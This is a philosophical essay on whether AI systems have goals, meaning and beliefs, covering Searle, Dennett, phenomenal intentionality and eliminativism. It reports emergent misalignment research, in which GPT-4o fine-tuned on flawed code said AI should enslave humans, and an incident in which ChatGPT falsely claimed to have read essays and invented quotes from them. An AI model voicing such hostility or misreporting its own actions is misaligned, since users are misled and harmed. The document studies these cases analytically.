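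Before the test with the wall, nobody knew whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, but there was already an answer, and the test revealed it. There can be an answer even if training favours neither goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in its training made colour matter more than shape, but the agent clearly preferred yellow things, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

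An agent may also have several goals. In a game called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. An agent that wanted keys only for opening chests would have no reason to do this, so the trained agent seems to have acquired a separate goal of getting keys.

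It is less clear that the CoinRun agent had two goals. Its training used an *actor* network to choose actions and a *critic* network to predict future points. The critic gave its highest predictions when the agent was touching the wall, but the actor made the agent run through it. The critic doesn't choose the agent's actions, so this looks more like a bad prediction than a second goal.

In other cases, there may be no fact about exactly what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. It might want that piece or any cheese, to eat it now or keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because we can always specify a goal more finely. This seems too strong, because experiments can answer many of these questions.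 For example, we could swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse still pursues the new piece.

Other questions may have no answer. If we started the CoinRun agent on the right, it might push against the wall in some levels, run left in others and stand still in the rest, with no pattern. Its training would then have given it neither a definite goal of going right nor one of getting away from the start. It would still be clear that the agent wasn't trying to reach the coin.

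### Narrow training that changed behaviour broadly

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did this. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

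The training examples fit the rule "write flawed code" and also much broader ones, such as "harm people who trust you". To test which features of the examples mattered, Betley and colleagues trained a model on similar flawed code, but had the user ask for it for a security class. The broad change did not appear, so the model's behaviour seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code and not just on its flaws.

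Similar changes have followed from training on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts. Researchers have even produced them with a very small adjustment to the weights, called a rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of weights W by

W → W + uvᵀ

where u and v are single lists of numbers. There is little room in these two lists for separate instructions about many subjects, so the adjustment probably brings out something that was already in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, support this explanation. They found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

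Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models learned the intended task before they changed more broadly, and stopping training early usually prevented the broad change while keeping over 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor properties of the training data made a large difference. Response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

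It is hard to say what goal, if any, a model has when a fifth of its answers are hostile. Something about the questions might determine which answers are hostile, in which case the model may have a goal that applies only under conditions nobody has yet identified. Zhang and colleagues' results make this more plausible. The model might instead have two personas with different goals, and chance might determine which one answers. If so, a conversation that starts with a hostile answer should usually stay hostile. But if hostile remarks came and went within a conversation and never formed a plan, the training would have given the model a tendency to say harmful things but not the goal of doing harm.

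## Is the meaning in AI systems borrowed from people?

The network that learned to add was adding numbers only because its researchers had decided which token stood for which number. If they had used the same tokens for positions on a dial, the same network would have been calculating turns of the dial. Philosophers say that a thing has *derived intentionality* when it is about something only because minds give it that meaning. If AI systems have no other kind of intentionality, a language model doesn't think about Paris any more than a guidebook does.

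A blue line on a map is about a river because a mapmaker chose blue for rivers and readers know the convention. The word "rain" is about rain because English speakers use it that way. A thought about rain seems to be about rain without needing a reader or a convention. On this view, thoughts have *original intentionality*, and maps and words borrow theirs from thoughts. Searle wrote in 1980 that we extend our own intentionality to our tools, which is why we naturally say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, though we don't mean it literally.

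Computers can borrow meaning too. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* quotes John Haugeland, who says that people look for a way to read a system's outputs that makes consistent sense given its inputs and its other outputs. A pocket calculator only moves digits around, but its rules always give correct sums when we read the digits as numbers.

### The Chinese room

Searle argued that a program can never give a computer more than this. He imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in symbols. He looks up their shapes in the book and follows its rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, they have asked for his favourite colour, and he has answered that it is blue but that he also likes green. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese.

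Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room supports the third step. Searle added that nothing about the symbols makes one reading of them correct. He could treat them as chess moves while someone at the window read them as stock market predictions. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines that do, but he denied that a machine could think just by running the right program.

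According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the system, like a single neuron, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and the symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He thought that neural networks wouldn't understand it either, because a gym full of people who speak only English could do the work of the neurons without any of them learning what a symbol meant.

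But Searle's ignorance doesn't show that nothing in the system has content. Suppose someone memorised Othello-GPT's weights and calculated its moves in their head, without knowing that the calculations had anything to do with a board game. The numbers they calculated would still track the discs, and changing those numbers would still change the moves to suit a different board. Searle could reply that the board is only our interpretation. Most other interpretations wouldn't fit how the numbers change, but structure alone rarely rules out all but one, so something else has to connect the symbols to the world.

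The *robot reply* adds such a connection by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and legs, so that some symbols come from what the robot sees and others make it walk. Searle imagined himself inside the robot, following the same rules without knowing where the symbols came from or what they did, and argued that he would understand no more than before. He also noted that people who make this reply concede his main point, because they add something to the program.

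Many theories of content are compatible with Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough for meaning. Teleosemanticists, for example, deny content to a network whose weights match a trained model's by luck, although both networks run the same program. They think the lucky network lacks the right history, and the man in the room doesn't have to know about that history. Searle's answer to the robot reply assumes that if the symbols meant anything, the man would know what they meant. That is a reasonable requirement for the man to understand Chinese, but not for a state of the robot to be about something. A state of a dog's brain can be about cats even though none of the dog's neurons knows anything about them.

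### A coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argued against the contrast between borrowed and original meaning, using the example of a coin detector in an American drinks machine. The detector goes into a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter or anything that resembles one closely enough. If a worthless piece of metal puts it into that state, the detector has made a mistake.

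Someone then moves the detector to a drinks machine in Panama. The local quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a US quarter, and differs only in the design stamped on it, which the detector can't register. Although nothing inside the detector has changed, the state now indicates quarter-balboas, and a US quarter causes a mistake.

Dennett called Panama "the poor man's Twin Earth". Twin Earth is a planet imagined by Hilary Putnam, where the lakes contain a different substance that looks and tastes like water. When people there think about what they call "water", they are thinking about that substance, even if they are just like us inside. Dennett holds that the content of human thoughts depends on use and history, just as the content of the detector's states does. If so, people have no special kind of meaning that machines must borrow.

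Those who agree with Searle can accept Putnam's point about water and still reject this conclusion. The detector's state is about balboas because the machine's owners want balboas. The content of thoughts on Twin Earth depends on what is in the lakes, but not on anyone's wishes or interpretations. Content can therefore depend on history without being borrowed from a mind. Evolution shaped human brains, for example, but it has no thoughts, so brains can't have borrowed their content from it.

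That reply protects original intentionality in people, but it may also allow it in some machines. If an unthinking process like evolution can give states their own content, perhaps training can too. Defenders of Searle might object that developers choose what to reward, so the content comes from them. But shepherds chose which dogs to breed, and when a sheepdog sees a sheep bolt, the content of its perception isn't borrowed from the shepherds.

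To exclude computers that merely run programs, Searle also claimed that producing a mind takes causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He compared this to photosynthesis, which might or might not be possible without chlorophyll. He didn't say which powers matter for intentionality, though he later tied intentionality to consciousness. Without knowing which powers matter, we can't tell whether a trained network lacks them.

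### Four things that can come apart

A museum guide tries to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but it comes out as "rats". An assistant tells a user that the museum opens on Mondays, because the user seems to hope so. In both cases, it is easy to confuse four things:

| | The guide | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the words mean in English | Rats are in the cat family | The museum opens on Mondays |
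| What the speaker means by them | Cats are in the cat family | The same as the words, if it means anything |
| What the speaker's inner state represents | Cats are in the cat family | Perhaps that the museum is closed on Mondays |
| What the employer or designers want | Visitors who learn about animals | Replies that help users |

The assistant's words certainly got their meanings from people, but that doesn't settle whether its inner states have content of their own. A photocopier produces meaningful words without representing anything they describe, and a rat in a maze probably represents the maze without having any words. People also borrow the meanings of their words. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other English speakers can tell them apart. Nobody would infer from this that his thoughts had only borrowed content.

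What the assistant's inner states represent depends on what they track, how the system uses them and perhaps why training preserved them. So one of these states could represent that the museum is closed even if the meaning of every word the assistant writes is borrowed from people.

### Libraries that write new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology that, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops this into a view called *bibliotechnism*. On this view, language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their text comes from text that people wrote.

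A copy easily inherits meaning from its original. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it. But language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs to explain how these sentences could inherit meaning.

One program picks single words at random from human writing. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, the sentence as a whole means nothing, like a sentence formed by wind in sand. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces the name in it. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false, and therefore meaningful. This sentence has meaning as a whole because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

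Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve *intelligibility*, where a text is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of its language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So even a new sentence can inherit from the training text both the meanings of its words and whatever binds them together.

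### New names for old and new things

Invented names are harder to explain as borrowed meaning. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but GPT-4 can't have inherited that reference from its training text if nobody had used the name for him. A model could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, and nobody could have written about those parts before.

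Perhaps some person's intentions give these names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find problems with each:

| Whose intentions | How they might help | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate replies in training | Their feedback fits the model's words to human goals | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| The model's creators | A thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its maker meant its numbers as temperatures | If one team built a model to chat and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first produced meaningful names |
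| The person who wrote the prompt | They want the new name to refer to whoever the text describes | A random process could produce the same prompt |
| The reader | They interpret the name in the way that gives them the most knowledge | If a frog's croak before rain happened to sound like "rain", people could learn from it, but it wouldn't be a word |

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the second option. It gives the example of a parent and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. If their bank's software wrote to "Samuel", the name would refer to one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank would be thinking of either. Dennett's example, in which the same detector means different things in different drinks machines, also makes the case of the two teams seem less odd.

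According to the essay, a model's names can't refer through the training text, because training uses that text only as data about sequences of words. That doesn't follow, since a photocopier responds only to patterns of ink, yet the name "Shakespeare" on a photocopy still refers to Shakespeare.

Bibliotechnists could instead deny that the invented names refer to anything, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this option. Or we could give up bibliotechnism and accept, as interpretationists can, that models intend to refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald count the invented names as some evidence that models have such intentions.

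The evidence from "Marion Starlight" seems weak. Suppose a fault in a publisher's software replaced "Robespierre" with "Marion Starlight" throughout a biography. The book would still be about Robespierre, though nobody intended the new name. In GPT-4, the state that usually leads to the word "Robespierre" might likewise have produced the invented name instead. Researchers could test this in an open model by replacing that state with the one for Danton and checking whether the life story changed to match. The parts of a new picture are better evidence, because the model has no older name for them.

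### Do a model's sentences mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that these outputs have even borrowed meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. They think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners would take her to mean a cricket bat. They say there is no fact about which kind a model means when it writes "bat".

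They don't require anyone to think consciously about meaning. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them leads her to speak. They argue that models lack even this, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind the text is about. But that is true only when the word first enters the network. Attention then adjusts the numbers to suit the context, and researchers have found that the adjusted numbers distinguish different senses of a word.

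Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on it would learn the same weights, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But photocopiers aren't sensitive to meaning either, and their copies would mean whatever the originals meant in that language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, so this kind of insensitivity isn't enough to make a text meaningless.

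On their view, a model's text has only *ersatz* meaning, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They think this pretence is often worthwhile. If someone asks which mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, the reader can learn something by taking "bat" to mean the animal.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić reply that even a person's sentence can be meaningful without the right intentions behind it. Someone in a trivia contest who says "rats" instead of "cats" has given a wrong answer, but it still means something. Or suppose a doctor tries to text a child a reminder about a test at 4pm but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse then tests a patient. The nurse did not merely imagine that the message meant something.

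Stone and Stojnić think that a word's identity depends on which item the speaker's language system selected and on that item's history. "Racket" for tennis goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. This also explains Sita's mistake. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false, whatever she intended. A model can also select between the two words, since its activations differ between the two senses.

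Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that slips have meaning only because the people who make them usually have intentions. They would then need to explain why a general capacity for intentions matters when the particular intention is missing or wrong. The history of the words and the way the system selected them seem to explain the meaning well enough.

Stone and Stojnić claim only that a chatbot's sentences have meaning, not that the chatbot means anything by them. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to some essays and asked whether it was really reading them. It replied that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines Guinzburg had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Its reply was false because of what the words mean in English. Whether it was also a lie depends on whether ChatGPT represented that it hadn't read the essays and was trying to make Guinzburg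 believe it had.

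## Does thought about the world require consciousness?

Searle used the Chinese room to argue that running a program isn't enough to make a system's states be about anything. He later argued that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. If he was right, an AI system without experiences has no beliefs about the world, however well it tracks the world. Whether any AI system has experiences is a separate question.

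### Content that comes from experience

Suppose you seem to see a picture hanging crooked on a wall. Horgan and Tienson (2002) point out that this experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of you and it is crooked. Now imagine a brain in a vat, stimulated by a computer to have experiences exactly like yours. It has never been near a picture, but it too seems to see a crooked one, and it is wrong if there isn't one. What the experience represents therefore seems to depend only on what it is like to have it. Philosophers call this kind of representation *phenomenal intentionality*.

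Horgan and Tienson think that conscious thoughts have a felt character too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about relatives who visit or about going to see them. They say that hearing the sentence one way feels different from hearing it the other way, even though the words sound the same. Critics reply that the difference may lie in the accompanying images, such as guests on the sofa or a long drive. Robert Wilson twice thought to himself that George Bush was president. The first time he had images and sounds of a speech on CNN, and the second time he noticed nothing of the kind. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that these arguments don't show that experience and content vary together in the way Horgan and Tienson's view requires.

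The example of the crooked picture supports the modest claim that some content comes from experience. The strong claim is that all original content does, so anything else with content gets it from experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), most defenders of the general approach accept the strong claim. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes the idea that content first enters the world with experience and is then "passed around" to things such as words, pictures and unconscious states.

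Angela Mendelovici goes further and holds that, strictly speaking, only conscious states have content. She also thinks that the experience of thinking something is too limited to supply all the contents we ordinarily ascribe to thoughts. She allows that thoughts represent the rest in a derived sense, but doesn't count this as genuine aboutness.

### The argument from determinacy

The most common argument for the strong claim starts from the puzzles about rabbits and quus:

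1. The physical and functional facts about a system never settle exactly what its states are about.
2. Some thoughts are about one definite thing.
3. So something else must settle what they are about, and only experience could do that.

To support the first step, Woodward argues that theories based on functional roles fail to predict that our thoughts have determinate content. But Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, replies that defenders of the argument have neither refuted the many physical answers one by one nor explained why all of them must fail. One such answer is Lewis's preference for natural contents, which favours addition over quus. The difficulties with the horse detector show that existing theories are incomplete, which is a weaker conclusion than the argument needs.

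My confidence that I am thinking about rabbits, and not about their undetached parts, is weak evidence for the second step, even though it makes the step seem obvious. Pautz asks us to imagine people who behave as we do and have the same sensory experiences, but have no further experience of thinking. They would insist just as confidently that their thoughts are definite, and anyone who believes that the experience of thinking makes content definite has to say that they are mistaken. We could also accept that beliefs about what we see are definite while beliefs about electrons or numbers are less so.

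The third step has the most serious problem, because it isn't clear that experience could distinguish addition from quus either. Jones's thought that two plus two is four may last a second, and it's hard to see what in that second of experience would rule out a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to consider. When Galen Strawson considers how experience could make content determinate, he answers, "It just can." Experience may have some content built in, as the experience of the crooked picture seems to. But we can say what would make the experience of the picture accurate, and nobody has explained in a similar way how an experience of adding excludes quus.

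Pautz also imagines giving a baby, for a few seconds, whatever experience adults have when they think that two plus two is four. The baby can't count, so it seems wrong to say it has had this thought. Horgan and Tienson could reply that, on their view, the thought also requires a rich network of other actual and possible experiences, which the baby lacks. But then the network helps determine what someone is thinking, and Jones's network contains only finitely many dispositions to calculate, which is how the puzzle about quus arose.

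The argument also commits its supporters to denying that physical facts fix experience, which many of them may not want to do. If physical facts fix our experiences, and experiences fix content, then physical facts fix content, which the argument's first step denies. But if physical facts don't fix experience, we need basic laws that connect certain brain states with the experience of meaning addition rather than quus, and nothing would explain why the laws don't connect those states with the experience of meaning quus instead. It would be simpler to say that meaning addition is itself a basic fact, and that doesn't require any special experience.

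Experience may help determine whether someone is representing a whole rabbit or only part of one. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, calls earlier claims that experience determines content "largely programmatic" and offers specific examples from perception. For instance, someone can attend to a whole rabbit or just to its ear, and this changes both what the experience is like and what it represents. But attention also changes what people say and do, so a functional theory could use it to explain content too.

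Pautz proposes that sensory experience and functional facts together fix all determinate content. Suppose Karl reaches for something round. He may want a round thing and believe one is there, or want a saucer of mud and believe that is there. Lewis's interpreter prefers the belief that fits Karl's evidence. Pautz argues that this evidence depends on Karl's experience of something round, and doubts that existing physical theories can explain what the experience represents. On this view, experience helps fix what thoughts are about, but not every thought needs a distinctive feeling. A functionalist would reply that the evidence is whatever information Karl's eyes supply, in which case a language model could get evidence from text.

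### Beliefs during sleep

Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Defenders of the strong claim have to explain how this is possible when the sleeper is having no experiences.

Searle's explanation begins with the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Someone can think of a man by name, for example, without realising that he is the Mad Strangler. Searle argued that no physical or functional fact about an unconscious state could determine how it represents its object, so the conscious state it could give rise to must determine this. His *connection principle* says that every state with content is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states. The sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital meets this condition, because they would consciously think so if woken and asked.

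Searle seems to have underestimated what functional facts can distinguish. Suppose an assistant has orders to keep the budget file, but deletes "draft7.xlsx" without registering that this is the budget file. It has two states about the same file, and they lead to different actions. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle's notion of a way of representing already includes consciousness, and that the argument fails if the notion is understood more neutrally. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that "could become conscious" has no suitable definition. Perhaps any brain state could become conscious with enough rewiring.

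A disposition to have conscious thoughts doesn't seem to be enough for belief either. A manager might sincerely think, whenever the subject comes up, that women are as capable as men, yet always give men the difficult work. We would naturally say that he unconsciously believes otherwise.

Unconscious perception is a harder case than sleep. In David Marr's theory of vision, the brain computes a sketch of the distance and slope of visible surfaces. People can't become conscious of this sketch in any ordinary sense, so Searle's principle implies that it has no content. Terry Horgan and George Graham instead hold that unconscious states can get content from their links with conscious ones. For example, an unconscious belief that the shop shuts at five may combine with the conscious thought "If it shuts at five, I should leave now" to produce a conscious decision to leave. Marr's sketch also belongs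 to a system that includes conscious states, so on their view it can have content.

Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. This interpreter, who need not exist, is perfectly rational, knows every other fact about the world, and makes the ascription consciously. His view resembles interpretationism, except that the content ultimately comes from the experience the interpreter would have.

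These views give different results for an AI system that we assume has no experience:

| View of unconscious states | The sleeper's belief about Paris | Marr's sketch | An AI system without experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have content if they could become conscious | Has content | No content | No content |
| They have content if they are suitably linked to conscious states in the same mind | Has content | Has content | No content |
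| They have the content that an ideal interpreter would ascribe | Has content | Has content | Has content if the interpreter would ascribe it |
| They never have content | No content | No content | No content |

So even the strong claim doesn't automatically rule out beliefs in such a system. If Kriegel is right, the system's belief that a file is in Archive could have the same standing as the sleeper's belief about Paris. On Mendelovici's view, in the last row, neither belief has content. She can still distinguish them, because the sleeper is disposed to have conscious thoughts about Paris and the AI system isn't. But nearly all of a person's beliefs are unconscious at any given moment, so on her view most human beliefs lack content too.

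### The case for content without consciousness

Cognitive scientists explain a great deal with unconscious representations. For example, someone may stumble because their visual system represents a step as level floor. Linguists suppose that people unconsciously represent the grammatical structure of a sentence when they understand it. Functional theories can explain what makes such a state wrong without mentioning experience, as teleosemantics does for the frog.

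Mendelovici and others reply that they can accept all of this science. They agree that the unconscious states track things and guide behaviour, and that treating them as representations is useful, but they deny that the states really represent anything. In their view, the visual system has something like Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, and calling these representations is only a convenient way of talking.

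If a state carries information, guides action and can be wrong, it is hard to see what else it needs to be about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mendelovici answers that merely tracking a thing doesn't explain how the subject can reason about it or have it in mind. The objection about reasoning seems answerable, because an assistant that uses a file's location to work out which folder to back up is doing at least some of what reasoning requires. Having something in mind may be different, if it means that the thing is consciously present to someone. Martin Davies suggested that Searle could be right about one kind of aboutness while cognitive science relies on another. I think this is the most plausible view, and it implies that only the kind of aboutness that involves being present to someone requires consciousness.

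### Sensing without consciousness, and the reverse

Many critics of language models say that the models can't think about the world because they have never seen or touched it. This objection is about senses, and a system could have either senses or consciousness without the other. A robot might use a camera to avoid obstacles and feel nothing. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2023) considers the reverse case, a *pure thinker* that is conscious but has never had senses or mental images.

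Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, one with no senses, could still do arithmetic, prove that there are infinitely many primes, and wonder what causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp what red is, and it probably couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular without some link to him. If it could also receive and understand text, it could think about Obama, because other people's use of his name would connect it to him. So having only text input doesn't by itself prevent a language model from thinking, though it may limit what the model can think.

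Pautz reaches a different conclusion about a similar being, whom he calls Nemo. Nemo has every experience that supposedly belongs to thinking, but no sensory experience. Pautz denies that Nemo could believe that two plus two is four, since Nemo has never counted anything or seemed to. But Chalmers's thinker can construct proofs, whereas Pautz gives Nemo only a series of experiences. The belief may depend on being able to reason with numbers, and sensing may just be how people usually acquire that ability.

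Pure thinkers are conscious by definition, so their possibility wouldn't show that a system without experience can think. Chalmers leaves arguments based on a lack of consciousness to be discussed separately. Similarly, adding a camera to a language model answers the objection about senses but not Searle's objection. The versions of GPT-4 with and without image input did about equally well on standardised tests, which suggests that image input adds little to the abilities those tests measure, but isn't evidence about whether either version had experiences.

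### What follows for a system without experience

Suppose that an assistant without experience has a state that tracks where the budget file is and guides its searches. If the strong claim is true, this state has no original content. On Searle's view or Horgan and Graham's, the assistant then doesn't believe that the file is in Archive, even if we could predict everything it does by ascribing that belief. On Kriegel's view, it still might believe this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that defenders usually make the strong claim only about states that actually exist, and can allow that other possible states have content without experience. An argument based on human minds might therefore not apply to every machine people could build.

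If only the modest claim is true, the assistant may lack some contents but not all. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned all the physical facts about colour in a black-and-white room. An assistant without experience could believe that tomatoes are red roughly as Mary does, without knowing what red looks like. Its belief about the file would be unaffected, since being in a folder doesn't seem to depend on how anything looks or feels.

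If neither claim is true, the content of the assistant's states depends entirely on things like information, function and use. Experience could still matter to whether the assistant *believes* what its states represent, because feelings such as surprise are part of Schwitzgebel's stereotype for belief.

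## Could there be no beliefs at all?

The theories of belief discussed so far disagree about machines, but they all assume that people have beliefs. *Eliminativism* denies that they do. Its defenders compare belief to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chemists eventually concluded that there was no such substance, and eliminativists expect psychologists to reach the same conclusion about beliefs and desires. Lycan notes that nobody accepts eliminativism without qualification, though several philosophers have thought it likely to be true.

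### Belief as part of a theory

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argued that people explain one another with a theory, which philosophers call *folk psychology*. One of its rough laws is that someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will also believe that q unless they are confused or distracted. Its laws about attitudes depend on relations between propositions, much as the laws of physics about masses and forces depend on relations between numbers. Like any theory, folk psychology could be false.

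Churchland thought folk psychology was probably false. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how infants learn before they have language, and that it has hardly improved since Sophocles. People also apply it to less than they used to. They once explained storms by the anger of the sea, for example. He also argued that it doesn't fit with neuroscience the way chemistry fits with physics. Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, that an incomplete theory need not be false. Folk psychology could fail to explain why people sleep and still correctly explain why someone skipped a party.

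Many philosophers also thought that neuroscience couldn't displace beliefs, because they defined a belief as whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it's made of. Churchland answered that alchemists could have defended themselves in the same way. They explained the shininess of metals by a spirit called mercury. They could have said that "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, to melt when heated, and so on. This would have protected alchemy from chemistry without making it a good theory. Likewise, defining belief by its role doesn't guarantee that the definition is useful. But alchemy predicted little that its practitioners didn't already know from experience, whereas people use beliefs to predict what others will do in new situations.

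Even if folk psychology is badly wrong, beliefs might still exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets exist. Demons, by contrast, disappeared from medicine because nothing in the modern explanation of strange behaviour is much like a demon. So eliminativists have to show that nothing in a mature science of the mind will be much like a belief.

Churchland's claim covers both people and machines, and he expected people to build real artificial intelligence eventually. By contrast, Shanahan's denial in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) concerns when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word may be wrong for what a language model says, although it would be right if a person said the same thing. One of Churchland's arguments applies better to people than to language models. He asked why a theory of thought should use elements modelled on sentences,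 when brains could do so much before they acquired language. Language models learned mainly from sentences, so finding something sentence-like in them would be less surprising.

### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave a more specific argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They said that folk psychology is committed to *propositional modularity*, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means roughly that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, and that one belief can be active while another is idle. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

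Their other example is Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief alone that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is normally a fact about whether Clouseau used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

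Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each of 16 sentences as a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for what it has. Ten of the sentences were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had not been trained on.

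No part of the network stored the fact that dogs have fur. Each weight helped to produce the answers to many sentences, and each answer depended on many weights. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and they could not pick out any of the differences as the new fact. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on identical sentences will also differ if they start from different random weights. But the argument doesn't depend on it:

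1. If there are beliefs, they are separate, meaningful states, and each can act while others are idle.
2. In a network like this, the same weights store every proposition, so it makes no sense to ask which of them produced an answer.
3. So nothing in the network is a belief.
4. If human memory works in the same way, people have no beliefs either.

Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works this way. They accepted that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could instead conclude that human memory must work differently.

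### Must a belief be a separate part?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, denies that separate causes need separate parts. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and this can be true even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. Similarly, beliefs could be discrete in psychology without being discrete in a description of the network's weights. Egan also argues that folk psychology makes no claim about how the brain stores beliefs. This seems right, since people successfully ascribed beliefs for thousands of years without knowing how brains work.

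We still need some way to tell which belief was active. Andy Clark suggested asking what the person would have done without a given belief. If I hadn't believed there had been a car crash, I wouldn't have called for help, but I would have called even if I hadn't believed that cats have fur. Stephen Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that this test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train wasn't active.

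Similarly, when researchers disable one layer of a language model, later layers often partly make up for it, so the model can still give the same answer without the state that originally produced it. But researchers can check whether the backup was active before they disabled anything, which nobody could do with Clouseau.

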